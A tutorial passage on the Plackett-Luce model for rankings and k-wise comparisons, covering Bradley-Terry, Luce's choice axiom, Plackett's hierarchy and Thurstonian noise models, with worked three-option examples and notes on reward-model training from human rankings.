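# Learning from rankings and k-wise comparisons: the Plackett-Luce model and its likelihood

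## What is a k-wise comparison, and why treat it as random?

A k-wise comparison is a judgement over K options that someone sees together, such as which of four wines is best, what order to interview five candidates in, or how nine chatbot answers to the same question rank. The Plackett-Luce model is the best-known way to turn many such judgements into a number for each option. *Spectral Ranking Inferences based on General Multiway Comparisons* (2023) lists web search, sports, education, voting and the training of ChatGPT among the areas where people need to combine rankings.

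AI developers collect such data because most people can tell which of a few answers they prefer, even though nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. The developers use these preferences to train a reward model, which scores new answers. For InstructGPT, an early example from OpenAI, people ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, according to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026).

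### Kinds of answer

The K options on offer make up the choice set. In a winner choice, a person reports only the best option. A person can also give a top-m ranking, which puts the best m options in order and leaves the rest unordered, or a full ranking of all K. *PAC Battling Bandits in the Plackett-Luce Model* (2018) defines all three as forms of feedback and treats the top-m ranking as the general case. With m = 1, it is a winner choice. With m = K − 1, it is already a full ranking, since only one option can be last, as *PLMIX* (2016), a paper on software for ranking data, points out.

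One can also skip the joint judgement and ask about the options two at a time. Four options make six pairs:

| Kind of answer | Example with options A, B, C, D | Number of possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| Winner | B | 4 |
| Top-2 ranking | B, then D | 12 |
| Full ranking | B, D, A, C | 24 |
| Six separate pairs | B over A, D over A, B over C, and so on | 64 |

Only 24 of the 64 patterns of pairwise choices fit a ranking. The other 40 contain a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. People sometimes produce cycles when they judge pairs one by one, but they cannot do so when they write down a ranking.

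Comparing items in separate pairs also takes more work than ranking them together. *Pareto-Optimal Anytime Algorithms via Bayesian Racing* (2026) calculates the difference for a contest between twelve optimisation algorithms. Comparing every pair eight times, with a fresh run of both algorithms each time, takes 528 comparisons and 1,056 runs. Running all twelve on eight test problems and ranking the results also gives eight comparisons per pair, but takes only 96 runs. However, the pairs within one ranking come from the same runs, so they are not independent evidence, and a model of the data has to allow for that.

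### Why the answers vary

People don't always give the same answer to the same question, so one full ranking may not settle the order. The psychologist Louis Thurstone started from this fact in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927). An observer shown the same two handwriting specimens on several occasions will sometimes prefer one and sometimes the other. Thurstone concluded that the impression a specimen makes fluctuates around a most common value.

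Forgetting does not explain all of this. *Revealed Preferences for Randomization* (Agranov and Ortoleva, 2022) describes a 2017 experiment in which participants were asked the same question several times in a row and knew it was a repeat. Even so, 71% of them changed their answer at least once.

Judgements of AI responses behave in much the same way. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of responses again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response both times in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. That is roughly what we would expect if, in each session, people independently picked their favoured response four times in five, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. This calculation ignores verdicts of "about the same" and treats every pair as equally close. The pairs surely weren't equally close, since the researchers found the "slightly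 better" judgements so unstable that they kept only the "much better" ones for testing models.

People also disagree with each other. In *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024), two groups of annotators judged 209 pairs of responses as better, worse or the same. The groups gave the same verdict on 70% of the pairs and opposite verdicts on 4.5%. On the remaining quarter or so, one group saw a difference and the other saw none, so most of the disagreement was over close calls.

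Some of this variation has ordinary causes. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists instructions, fatigue, interface design, culture and expertise, and adds that there may be no single right preference, since one user may find an answer thorough and another may find it long-winded. Removing a few careless annotators would not fix the problem. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) searched two public datasets for cases where one annotator gave similar prompt-and-response pairs scores at least 15 points apart, and found that the typical annotator did this routinely. Some of those gaps may reflect real differences between the prompts, since the pairs were similar but not identical.

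The probability of picking A can therefore mean either how often one person would pick A if asked many times, or the share of a population that picks A when each member answers once. Thurstone was willing to extend his model from a single observer to a group, provided the group "is not split in some curious way" by prejudices for or against particular features. The formulas below are the same under both readings, but his condition matters a good deal when a population contains camps with opposite tastes.

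The main reason for fitting a probability model is that the rate at which answers flip measures how far apart the options are. If A beats B 95 times in 100, A is far ahead, but if A wins only 55 times, the two are close. A majority vote discards this information because A wins in both cases. If judges were perfectly consistent, we could learn the order of the options from their answers but not the size of the gaps between them.

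### Worths and scores

The simplest such model gives each option i a positive number w_i, its worth. The chance that an option wins is its worth divided by the total worth on offer:

P(i wins from S) = w_i / (sum of w_k over every option k in S)

where S is the choice set. *Finite-Sample Valid Rank Confidence Sets* (2025) uses this rule for data in which only the winner is on record, and mentions peer review, consumer surveys and recommendation systems as sources of such data.

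The example used throughout has three options, A, B and C, with worths 5, 3 and 2. The worths add up to 10, so A wins the three-way choice with probability 0.5, B with 0.3 and C with 0.2. Without C, the total is 8, so A beats B with probability 5/8 (0.625). Likewise, A beats C with probability 5/7 (about 0.71), and B beats C with probability 3/5 (0.6).

These preferences are weaker than they may look. If someone chooses between A and B twice, picking A with probability 5/8 each time, the two choices will match only 53% of the time.

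Worths of 50, 30 and 20 would give the same probabilities, so only the ratios between worths affect the probabilities. Analysts fix the scale by convention, for instance by making the worths sum to one.

It is often handier to work with the logarithm of the worth, r = log w, which is the option's score. In the example the scores are about 1.61, 1.10 and 0.69. Since w = exp(r), the rule becomes

P(i wins from S) = exp(r_i) / (sum of exp(r_k) over every option k in S)

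and in this form machine-learning researchers call it the softmax. A worth has to be positive, but a score can be any number at all, which suits a neural network whose output has no natural limits. When an AI model computes the score of a response, the usual name for it is the reward. Ratios of worths turn into differences of scores, so adding the same constant to every score changes nothing.

With two options the rule is the Bradley-Terry model:

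P(A beats B) = w_A / (w_A + w_B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

The right-hand side is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve. It equals one half when the two scores are equal and approaches one as r_A − r_B grows. Here r_A − r_B is about 0.51, which gives 0.625 again.

This model is restrictive even for pairs. Three options have three pairwise probabilities but only two free worths once the scale is fixed, so two of the probabilities determine the third. If the odds are 5 to 3 for A against B and 3 to 2 for B against C, they must multiply to give 5 to 2 for A against C. No choice of worths can therefore produce a rock-paper-scissors pattern, where A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) collects the arguments that lead to the model, including one from 1955 that needs little more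 than this multiplication of odds.

### Likelihood

In practice nobody knows the worths. What one has is a record of answers, and the task is to work back from it.

Suppose A and B meet eight times and A wins five. This is the same problem as estimating the bias of a coin from eight tosses. Write p for the chance that A wins, and assume that the comparisons are independent. The probability of that particular run of results is

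L(p) = p⁵ × (1 − p)³

Read as a function of p, with the results held fixed, this is the likelihood. At p = 0.5 it is 0.0039, at p = 0.625 it is 0.0050, and at p = 0.8 it has fallen to 0.0026. Maximum likelihood means choosing the value under which the observed results were most probable. To find it, take the logarithm, 5 log p + 3 log(1 − p), which peaks in the same place, and set its slope to zero:

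5/p − 3/(1 − p) = 0, so p = 5/8

Under the Bradley-Terry model, p = 5/8 means that w_A / w_B = 5/3. The record fixes the ratio and leaves the scale open.

The likelihood at one half is more than three quarters of the likelihood at the peak, so eight comparisons are barely enough to distinguish a 5-to-3 favourite from an even match. The estimate is the best single guess, but it is not very reliable with so little data.

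With more options, the likelihood is the product of the probabilities of all the recorded comparisons. If A had also beaten C in five of seven meetings and B had beaten C in three of five, worths of 5, 3 and 2 would match every proportion exactly. Real counts rarely allow an exact match. Maximum likelihood picks the worths that make the whole record most probable, and the resulting proportions usually differ slightly from the observed ones. As Lambert explains, reward models are trained on the same principle, with a language model computing the scores from the text.

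### Luce's choice axiom

So far the rule for larger choice sets has been a convenient assumption. The psychologist Duncan Luce showed in 1959 what one has to believe about choice in order to arrive at it. Luce's choice axiom is the assumption that the odds between two options do not depend on what else is on offer. In symbols, if A and B both belong to a choice set S, and S is part of a larger choice set T, then

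P_S(A) / P_S(B) = P_T(A) / P_T(B)

where P_S(A) is the probability of choosing A from S. Luce wrote the axiom in an equivalent form, which Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, and Hamilton and colleagues both build on:

P_S(A) = P_T(A) / (sum of P_T(k) over every option k in S)

In the running example, T holds all three options and S holds A and B. The right-hand side is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.3), which is 0.625, as before. The odds of A against B are 5 to 3 whether or not C is one of the options.

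Luce's own motivation was a choice made in two stages. A person first narrows the field to A and B with probability 0.8, then picks A from those two with probability 0.625. The product is 0.5, which equals the probability of picking A directly from the full set. Luce argued that how someone narrows the field should not affect their final choice in a simple decision, but expected that it would in complicated ones.

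We can define each option's worth as its probability of winning from the full set, times any positive constant. When we substitute these worths into Luce's form of the axiom, the constant cancels, leaving the rule that an option's chance of being chosen is proportional to its worth. The converse also holds, so the axiom and the rule are equivalent. Yellott adds the condition that no choice probability is exactly zero or one, which keeps every worth positive.

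Data on pairs alone can refute the axiom but cannot confirm it. The axiom implies the Bradley-Terry model, in which the odds of A against C must equal the odds of A against B times the odds of B against C, and data on pairs can show that this rule fails. But the pairs may fit the model perfectly while the odds of A against B still change when C is added. *Pareto-Optimal Anytime Algorithms via Bayesian Racing* points out that how often A rather than B comes out best of a set could well depend on what else is in the set. If the axiom does hold, an analyst can drop an option from the data and the remaining worths keep their meaning.

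### From 1927 to 1975

In Thurstone's 1927 theory, each option produced a fluctuating impression, with normally distributed noise, and the stronger impression won. The theory did not use worths. A year later the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, who wanted to rate chess players, wrote down the model w_A / (w_A + w_B). According to Hamilton and colleagues, paired comparison then saw little development for about a quarter of a century. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry independently rediscovered Zermelo's formula in 1952, and it has carried their names since. In 1959 Luce derived the same formula from his choice axiom and extended it to choice sets of any size, which is why some authors call it the Bradley-Terry-Luce model.

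Everything so far concerns the choice of a single winner. In 1975, the statistician Robin Plackett extended this to whole rankings by treating a ranking of K options as K − 1 successive choices, each picking a winner from the options still left. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023) applies this model to people's rankings of K responses to one prompt. When K = 2, it is the Bradley-Terry model.

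## How does a ranking become a sequence of winner choices?

Plackett treats the ranking B, A, C as two winner choices, first B from all three options and then A from the remaining two. The winner-removal likelihood multiplies the probabilities of these choices to get the probability of the ranking. Deriving its best-known form, the Plackett-Luce model, takes three steps. The first is true of any ranking, but the other two add assumptions that may be false.

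### The chain rule

The probability of the whole ranking is

P(B, A, C) = P(B first) × P(A second, given B first) × P(C third, given B first and A second)

The last factor is always 1, because C is the only option left. This factorization is the chain rule of probability. It concerns only the finished list, so it holds however the person arrived at that list. For example, it would still hold if people rank as Marden (2017) suspects in *Notes on Statistical Models for Ranking Data*, by a complicated mixture of steps such as throwing out the worst option, sorting the rest into groups and then comparing pairs within each group.

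The chain rule holds for any probability distribution over rankings, so it makes no predictions by itself. Three options have six possible rankings, whose probabilities must add up to one, so five of them are free. The chain rule replaces these with five other free probabilities: two for first place, and one for second place after each of the three possible winners. Four options have 23 free probabilities, and ten options have more than 3.6 million. Each factor can depend on all the earlier choices, so the chance that an option comes fourth could be different for every order in which three others took the places above it.

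### Luce's ranking postulate

The second step discards most of that history. It assumes that the probabilities at each stage depend on which options remain, but not on the order in which the others left. If A and B have taken the first two places out of four, C must be equally likely to come third whether the list began A, B or B, A. Luce proposed this in 1959 as his ranking postulate. Csiszár (2009), in *On L-decomposability of random orderings*, uses the later name L-decomposability, in which the L stands for Luce. In symbols, every choice set S has its own choice probabilities P_S(i), which add up to one, and a ranking x₁, x₂, …, x_K has the probability

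P(x₁, x₂, …, x_K) = P_S₁(x₁) × P_S₂(x₂) × … × P_S_{K−1}(x_{K−1})

where S₁ holds all K options, S₂ holds all except x₁, and so on down to the last two. This is the winner-removal likelihood in its general form.

The places in a ranking depend on each other, even though we multiply the probabilities of the choices. If A comes first, A cannot also come second. *Learning Rich Rankings* (Seshadri, Ragain and Ugander, 2023) stresses that the choices are independent only once we know the set from which each was made.

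Csiszár gives an equivalent condition that is easier to check against data. Given which options filled the top k places, the order among them must be independent of the order of the rest. A divided population can easily break this condition. For example, if half the people answer A, B, C, D and the other half B, A, D, C, we can determine the order of the last two options from the order of the first two.

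With three options, the postulate adds no restriction, because only one option has left before the final choice between two. Four is the smallest number of options for which it does. Each of the six pairs that might remain at the end can arise in two ways, depending on which of the other two options left first. The postulate requires the same choice probabilities in both cases, which reduces the free numbers by six, from 23 to 17. For K options, Csiszár's count is 2^K × (K/2 − 1) + 1. The table compares it with the count for the Plackett-Luce model, whose only parameters are the worths, with their scale fixed.

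| Options ranked | Free numbers with no assumption | With the ranking postulate | Plackett-Luce model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| 4 | 23 | 17 | 3 |
| 5 | 119 | 49 | 4 |
| 10 | 3,628,799 | 4,097 | 9 |

In Luce's theory, the stage probabilities also describe direct choices from the remaining items, so the chance that B comes second after A has left is also the chance that someone picks B when offered only B and C. The choice axiom does not guarantee this. *Independence of Alternatives in ranking models* (Lambrecht, 2020) gives an example in which A is twice as likely to win as either B or C, both in pairs and among all three, while B and C are equally matched. These winner choices satisfy the choice axiom, but people might produce the ranking A, B, C half the time and the rankings B, A, C and C, A, B a quarter of the time each. A would then finish ahead of B in 75% of rankings,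 although A wins only two-thirds of direct choices between them.

After A has won, B always comes second, even though B and C are evenly matched when offered as a pair. This mismatch is visible only in data that include both rankings and direct choices, so anyone who wants to combine the two, or predict one from the other, needs the stronger form of the postulate.

### The Plackett-Luce formula

The third step applies Luce's choice axiom at every stage, with the same worths throughout. Each factor becomes the winner's worth divided by the total worth still on offer:

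P(x₁, x₂, …, x_K) = [w_x₁ / (w_x₁ + … + w_x_K)] × [w_x₂ / (w_x₂ + … + w_x_K)] × … × [w_x_{K−1} / (w_x_{K−1} + w_x_K)]

Some authors include a factor for the last option, but it is w_x_K / w_x_K, which equals 1. Here is the calculation for the running example, where A, B and C have worths 5, 3 and 2.

| Ranking | First choice | Second choice | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 5/10 | 3/5 | 0.300 |
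| A, C, B | 5/10 | 2/5 | 0.200 |
| B, A, C | 3/10 | 5/7 | 0.214 |
| B, C, A | 3/10 | 2/7 | 0.086 |
| C, A, B | 2/10 | 5/8 | 0.125 |
| C, B, A | 2/10 | 3/8 | 0.075 |

The six probabilities add up to 1. Under this model, the most probable ranking always lists the options in order of worth, according to *Statistical Inference for Incomplete Ranking Data* (2017). Here that ranking has a probability of only 30%, even with just three options, so a judge who reports a different order may still be consistent with the model.

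Ragain and Ugander (2018), in *Choosing to Rank*, prove that the winner-removal probabilities of all rankings add up to 1 for any choice probabilities, whether or not they satisfy the choice axiom. With two options, there are two rankings, and their probabilities add up to 1. With three options, once the winner is chosen, the probabilities of the two possible orders of the others add up to 1. The probabilities of all rankings with that winner therefore add up to its chance of winning, and the three options' chances of winning add up to 1. The same argument extends to four options, five and so on.

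Multiplying the three Bradley-Terry paired-comparison probabilities behind each ranking gives six products that sum to only 0.786, because the remaining 0.214 is the probability of cycles. This shortfall depends on the worths, so a distribution over rankings built this way needs a correction that also depends on them, while the winner-removal likelihood needs none.

The ranking postulate can hold without the choice axiom. The Mallows model, another common model of rankings, starts from a reference order and makes a ranking less probable by a fixed factor for every pair that it reverses. Suppose the reference order is A, B, C and the factor is one half. Ragain and Ugander describe the equivalent winner choices, in which an option's chance of being picked halves for each remaining option above it in the reference order. The odds of A against C are therefore 4 to 1 when all three options remain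 and 2 to 1 once B has been picked. The order in which earlier options were picked doesn't affect these chances, so the postulate holds, but the odds between A and C depend on whether B remains, which violates the choice axiom.

### Rankings of part of the set

We can also add probabilities in the table to find how likely one item is to finish ahead of another. A finishes ahead of B in the rankings A, B, C; A, C, B; and C, A, B, so the probability is 0.300 + 0.200 + 0.125 = 0.625. This is 5/8, the Bradley-Terry value for a direct choice between A and B. Likewise, A finishes ahead of C with probability 5/7, and B finishes ahead of C with probability 3/5.

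Ragain and Ugander credit Luce with the theorem that this agreement holds for every pair. It also holds for subsets of any size. If people rank K options according to the Plackett-Luce model and we cross out some of the options, the order of the rest still follows the model with the same worths.

To prove this, let S be the subset we keep and W_S the total worth of its members. Suppose that none of them has left yet, and that the other options still on offer have total worth V. The next winner is a particular member i of S with probability w_i / (W_S + V). It is some member of S with probability W_S / (W_S + V). Given that the next winner comes from S, then, it is i with probability

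[w_i / (W_S + V)] / [W_S / (W_S + V)] = w_i / W_S

Because V cancels, the probability doesn't depend on how many of the other options have already been ranked. The probability that i appears first among the members of S is therefore w_i / W_S. *Preselection Bandits* (2019) gives the same formula for an option coming first within a subset. After i is removed, the same argument applies to the rest of S, and so on until one member remains. Multiplying these probabilities gives the Plackett-Luce formula for S.

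Drawing balls from a vase, an example Marden takes from work by Silverberg in 1980, makes the result almost obvious. The vase holds a limitless supply of balls, half of them marked A, three-tenths B and two-tenths C. We draw balls one at a time and write down each letter when it first appears. The resulting lists have exactly the Plackett-Luce probabilities. Whether A comes before B depends only on the first ball that isn't a C, which is an A with probability 5/8.

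This property lets an analyst combine rankings of different sets. For example, one person may rank A, B and C, while another ranks B, C and D. B and C have the same worths in both rankings, so a single set of worths can describe all the data.

The subset must not depend on the result, however. Suppose a website publishes only the top two of the three options, in order. When C comes last, A precedes B with probability 0.300 / (0.300 + 0.214), or about 0.583, rather than 0.625. An analyst who treated the published pairs as ordinary paired comparisons would therefore underestimate A's advantage over B. When C comes first, A still precedes B with probability 0.125 / 0.200 = 0.625. Under the Plackett-Luce model, learning which option came last changes the odds among the others, although learning which came first does not. This is why a model that builds the ranking from the bottom, by removing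 losers instead of winners, generally gives different probabilities.

### Top-m rankings and single winners

For a top-m ranking, the product simply stops after m factors:

P(x₁, …, x_m on top, in that order) = product over i = 1 to m of w_x_i / (total worth of all options except x₁, …, x_{i−1})

If we add an option D with worth 10 to the running example, the total worth becomes 20. The top-2 ranking "B, then D" has probability 3/20 × 10/17, or about 0.088. Adding the probabilities of the two full rankings that begin with B and D, in that order, gives the same number, because once B and D are placed, the probabilities of the two possible orders of A and C add up to one. The denominators must include A and C even though the person did not rank them, because B and D were chosen over both. Leaving them out would treat the answer as a comparison of only B and D, with probability 3/13, and would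 lose the information that both finished ahead of A and C.

The likelihood can combine lists of different lengths. Ragain and Ugander use data from the 2002 Irish election in Dublin North, where 43,942 people voted and could rank as many of the twelve candidates as they liked. Each ballot contributes one factor for every candidate it lists, except that a twelfth would add nothing because only one candidate remains. Ragain and Ugander prove that, for any fixed length m, the probabilities of all top-m rankings add up to one, again for any choice probabilities. But the likelihood takes the length of each ballot as given. If voters stop when they dislike everyone who remains, it does not use the information in where they stop.

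A person might also tick the best two options without ordering them. This response is not a top-m ranking, and its probability is the sum of the probabilities of the two possible orders. In the three-option example, A and B fill the top two places with probability 0.300 + 0.214 = 0.514.

With m = 1, only the first factor is left, which is the softmax rule for a winner choice. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (2024) points out that every factor in the full product has this same form, and that machine-learning systems use the same function to assign inputs to one of several classes. A full ranking of nine chatbot answers therefore amounts to eight classification problems, with nine possible labels in the first and two in the last.

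The connection is clearest in logarithms. Using scores r = log w, the log-likelihood of a full ranking is

log P = sum over i = 1 to K − 1 of [r_x_i − log(exp(r_x_i) + … + exp(r_x_K))]

For B, A, C this gives (1.10 − 2.30) + (1.61 − 1.95), or about −1.54, the logarithm of 0.214. For several independent rankings, we add their log-likelihoods. Seshadri and colleagues note that fitting a winner-removal model to a set of full rankings is the same as fitting a choice model to the choices they contain, K − 1 for each ranking. So any method that learns from winner choices can also learn from rankings.

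### Plackett's hierarchy of models

The formula follows from two assumptions Luce made in 1959. Plackett later reached it by thinking about horse races, where the contest for second place is a race among the remaining horses.

But the formula was only the simplest useful case of what Plackett (1975) proposed in *The Analysis of Permutations*. Plackett defined a distribution over the r! rankings of r options with up to r! − 1 parameters, enough to reproduce any set of ranking probabilities. Dansie (1988), in a thesis also called *The Analysis of Permutations*, explains how the parameters enter in stages. With no parameters, all rankings are equally likely. The first stage adds r − 1 parameters for the options' chances of coming first. Stopping there gives what we now call the Plackett-Luce model.

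The second stage lets the first winner affect the contest for second place. For each possible winner, the second-stage parameters compare the odds between two other options for second place with the odds between them for first place. A parameter of zero means that removing the winner does not change those odds, and if all the second-stage parameters are zero, the model reduces to Plackett-Luce. In an election, non-zero values could capture voters who rank two members of the same party first and second. With four options, the model needs 3 parameters for the first stage, 11 in total through the second and 23 through the third. With ten options, the corresponding totals are 9, 89 and 719.

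When the analyst stops at the second stage, the probability of the ranking A, B, C, D is

P_AB × P_BC / (P_BC + P_BD)

where P_AB is the probability that A comes first and B second. The contest between C and D for third place depends on B, which came just before them, but no longer on A. Had the list begun B, A, their chances would have come from P_AC and P_AD instead. In general these chances differ, so the second-stage model breaks Luce's ranking postulate. Plackett's hierarchy therefore relaxes the simple model in a different direction from Luce's theory. Luce's postulate allows the chances at each stage to vary freely with the set of options that remain, while Plackett's second stage allows them to depend on who finished last among the winners so far.

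The higher stages are hard to use with long lists. Dansie concentrates on data with three or four options, where there are usually far more people than possible rankings. With ten options, data like that would need many millions of people.

### Starting from the ranking

Luce started with choices and built rankings out of them, whereas Bamber, Goodman and Nguyen (2020), in *A new axiomatization of Luce’s model of choice and ranking*, start with rankings. They assume that a person has a preference ranking, which may vary from one occasion to the next, and that its probabilities satisfy a condition they call Independence from the Past. When the options are split into two groups, S and T, this condition requires the order within T to be independent of the event that all of S comes first in a particular order.

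Independence from the Past is a stronger assumption than Luce's ranking postulate. The postulate requires only that the order in which the members of S left has no effect on what follows, while Independence from the Past also requires that their having left first has no effect. In Lambrecht's example, A finishes ahead of B in 75% of all rankings but in 100% of those where C comes first. The postulate allows this, at least if we look at the rankings alone, but Independence from the Past does not.

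The Plackett-Luce formula follows in a few lines. Write p_i for the probability that option i comes first overall, p_T for the sum of these probabilities over a group T, and Q_T(i) for the probability that i finishes ahead of the rest of T. This can happen in two ways. Either i comes first overall, or an option outside T comes first and i still leads the members of T. By the independence condition, a win by an outsider does not change i's chance of leading T, so

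Q_T(i) = p_i + (1 − p_T) × Q_T(i)

and therefore Q_T(i) = p_i / p_T. In the running example, the chance that A finishes ahead of B is 0.5 + 0.2 × Q, where Q is that same chance, and solving for Q gives 0.625 once more.

The condition also implies that Q_T(i) is the probability that i comes next after all the options outside T have been removed, in any order. Every factor in the chain rule is then p_i / p_T, which is the Plackett-Luce formula with the first-place probabilities as worths.

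To derive Luce's choice axiom from this account of rankings, Bamber and colleagues add the assumption that someone choosing from a smaller set takes the available option that is highest in their ranking. The probability of choosing i from T is then Q_T(i), and the odds between two options are the same in every set that contains both.

So someone who rejects the axiom but thinks that people choose by consulting a ranking must hold that the ranking itself violates independence. This is easy to imagine in a mixed group of diners, where those who rank one vegetarian dish first are probably more likely than the others to rank a second vegetarian dish above the steak.

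## When do Thurstone's noisy utilities give the same ranking probabilities?

The Plackett-Luce formula gives the probability of each ranking but does not explain why a judge's answers vary. In Thurstone's theory, they vary because each option produces a noisy utility and the judge orders the options by those utilities. If the noise is independent and follows a Gumbel distribution, which is skewed, the rankings have exactly the Plackett-Luce probabilities. The normal noise that Thurstone used gives probabilities that are close but not equal.

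### Thurstone's law of comparative judgement

Thurstone described each option by the mean, S, and standard deviation, σ, of the impression it makes. He also allowed for a correlation, ρ, between the impressions of two options in the same judgement. This correlation may be positive, as when a generous mood makes two handwriting specimens both look better than usual, or negative, as when an unusually fine specimen makes the one beside it look worse.

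If the impressions are normally distributed, so is the difference between them. Let p be the proportion of judgements in which option 1 beats option 2, and let x be the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. Thurstone's law of comparative judgement is then

S₁ − S₂ = x × √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂)

With a separate correlation for every pair, there would always be more unknowns than observed proportions. Thurstone therefore assumed one correlation for all pairs, which leaves 2n − 1 unknowns for n options, so an analyst needs at least five options to solve for them. He then added further simplifications and called the simplest version Case V. It sets ρ to zero and gives every option the same σ. With σ as the unit of measurement, the law becomes

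S₁ − S₂ = √2 × x

If A beats B five times in eight, x is about 0.319, so A's average impression is about 0.451 standard deviations above B's. Thurstone recommended Case V only for rather coarse scaling, but he used it in *An Experimental Study of Nationality Preferences*, which applied the law to a group of people instead of a single observer.

Case V's assumption of zero correlation can be relaxed. Yellott shows that any correlation gives the same predictions, apart from a change of units, as long as it is the same for every pair. For example, a mood that raises all the impressions equally does not change their order.

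Thurstone was less sure about the normal distribution. He spaced his scale so that impressions would be normally distributed on it, but suggested trying triangular and other distributions to see which fitted the data best. A random utility model leaves this open. As *PAC Battling Bandits in the Plackett-Luce Model* defines it, each option draws a utility from its own distribution, and the option with the highest utility wins. Most of the results below concern a narrower class, which *Leading the field* (2014) traces to work by Daniels in 1950. Here the utility of option i is

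U_i = m_i + X_i

where m_i is a fixed number and the noise terms X_i are independent and all have the same distribution. With normal noise, this is Case V.

### One draw of noise or several

Marden compares two ways to produce a ranking from noisy utilities. In the one-draw method, the judge forms a single impression of each option and sorts the options by these impressions. The ranking B, A, C then requires U_B > U_A > U_C. In the fresh-draw method, the judge uses the first impressions only to pick a winner, then forms new impressions of the remaining options. The ranking B, A, C then requires B to have the highest of the three utilities in the first round and A to beat C in an independent second round.

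If the utilities are drawn once, removing an option never changes the order of the others, so a person's choice from a smaller set is always the option in it that they rank highest. If the utilities are drawn afresh at each stage, the choice probabilities equal those in a direct choice among the remaining options, as Luce's theory requires. The Plackett-Luce model has both properties, but for most kinds of noise each method gives only one of them.

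### The exponential race

With Gumbel noise, the two methods give the same probabilities. The easiest proof replaces utilities with arrival times. Suppose that each option arrives after a random wait and that the order of arrival is the ranking. The waits are independent, and the chance that option i has not arrived by time t is

P(Y_i > t) = exp(−w_i t)

This is the exponential distribution with rate w_i. In the running example, the worths 5, 3 and 2 become rates per hour, so A takes 12 minutes on average, B takes 20 and C takes 30.

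To find the chance that A arrives first, note that nobody has arrived by time t with probability exp(−5t) × exp(−3t) × exp(−2t) = exp(−10t). If nobody has, A arrives in the next instant dt with probability 5 dt. Adding up over all times gives

P(A first) = ∫ 5 exp(−10t) dt = 5/10

with the integral running from zero to infinity. In general, the chance that option i arrives first is its rate divided by the total rate, which is the rule for a winner choice.

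The rest of the proof uses the fact that exponential waits are memoryless. If an option has not arrived by time s, the chance that it takes at least t longer is

P(Y_i > s + t) / P(Y_i > s) = exp(−w_i t)

which is what it was at the start. So if B arrives first, the remaining waits for A and C are just like new ones. The race restarts between those two, and A wins it with probability 5/7. The ranking B, A, C therefore has probability 3/10 × 5/7, and repeating the argument for longer lists gives the Plackett-Luce formula. *Computational and Statistical Tradeoffs in Learning to Rank* (2016) uses the same property to read the model as a sequence of choices.

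Although the race looks like a series of separate contests, it needs only one draw, since we can fix all the waiting times before it begins. To turn them into utilities, take U_i = −log Y_i, so that the earliest arrival has the highest utility. An exponential wait with rate w_i is a wait E_i with rate 1 divided by w_i, so

U_i = log w_i − log E_i = r_i + G_i

where r_i is the option's score and G_i = −log E_i is the noise. Its distribution function is

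P(G ≤ g) = P(E ≥ exp(−g)) = exp(−exp(−g))

This is the Gumbel distribution. It has a single hump like the normal distribution but a longer tail on the right. Its mean is about 0.577 and its standard deviation is about 1.28. Yellott credits Holman and Marley with discovering that Gumbel noise gives Luce's choice probabilities.

One can therefore simulate a Plackett-Luce ranking by adding independent Gumbel noise to the scores and sorting the results once. *Hierarchical Partial-Order Models for Ranking* (2026) bases a new ranking model on the same construction.

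The vase from which we drew lettered balls is a version of this race. If the draws happen at random moments, the time until each letter first appears is exponential. A self-organising list, which *Leading the field* mentions, is the same race with time reversed. Suppose a library moves each requested book to the front of the shelf, and the chance of a request is proportional to the book's worth. In the long run, the order on the shelf follows the Plackett-Luce model, because the books are ordered by how recently someone asked for them.

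Because the two methods give the same ranking probabilities, a good fit to the Plackett-Luce model cannot show which of them produced the rankings. The model can fit even when nobody chooses winners in stages. *Pareto-Optimal Anytime Algorithms via Bayesian Racing* runs each algorithm on a test problem and ranks the results, so one draw of noise describes the process more literally. Marden suspects that the agreement between the two methods is "a bit of a fluke" and not a sign of a deep connection.

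### What changes with normal noise

For any independent noise with density f and distribution function F, the one-draw probability of the ranking B, A, C is

P(B, A, C) = ∫ f(u − m_A) × [1 − F(u − m_B)] × F(u − m_C) du

Here u is the utility of A, the option in the middle. The formula multiplies the density of that utility by the probabilities that B lies above it and C below it, then integrates over u. With more options, the probability is a nested integral over all utilities that satisfy U₁ > U₂ > … > U_K, and it has no simple closed form under normal noise. Henery (1981), in *Place probabilities in normal order statistics models for horse races*, used a Taylor series in the options' means to approximate the probability that a given option has the k-th largest utility.

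We can see how much the noise matters by fitting Case V to the running example. Setting m_A − m_B to 0.451 and m_B − m_C to 0.358 gives A a 0.625 chance of beating B, and B a 0.6 chance of beating C, as before. A then beats C with probability 0.716, against 0.714 in the Bradley-Terry model. Luce had already published a table in 1959 that showed how closely the two models agree on pairs. The probabilities of full rankings differ more:

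| Ranking | Normal noise, one draw | Normal noise, fresh draws | Plackett-Luce |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.301 | 0.310 | 0.300 |
| A, C, B | 0.216 | 0.207 | 0.200 |
| B, A, C | 0.199 | 0.214 | 0.214 |
| B, C, A | 0.100 | 0.085 | 0.086 |
| C, A, B | 0.108 | 0.115 | 0.125 |
| C, B, A | 0.076 | 0.069 | 0.075 |

With one draw of normal noise, the result of the first stage affects the second. When B comes first, A finishes ahead of C in only 67% of cases, though A beats C in 72% of direct choices. B's win is evidence that both A and C had poor draws, but it lowers our estimate of A's utility more because A is the stronger option. Under Gumbel noise, B's win also lowers our estimate of both utilities, but the odds that A finishes ahead of C stay at 5 to 2.

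With fresh draws, the probabilities of the three rankings that place A ahead of C add up to 0.732, which differs from the probability of choosing A over C directly. An analyst using this model therefore cannot drop B from the rankings and keep the same probabilities for the rest.

Yellott (1980), in *Generalized Thurstone Models for Ranking*, gives an identity that explains why the methods disagree. Under the one-draw method, B finishes ahead of C either by winning outright or by coming second to A. Therefore

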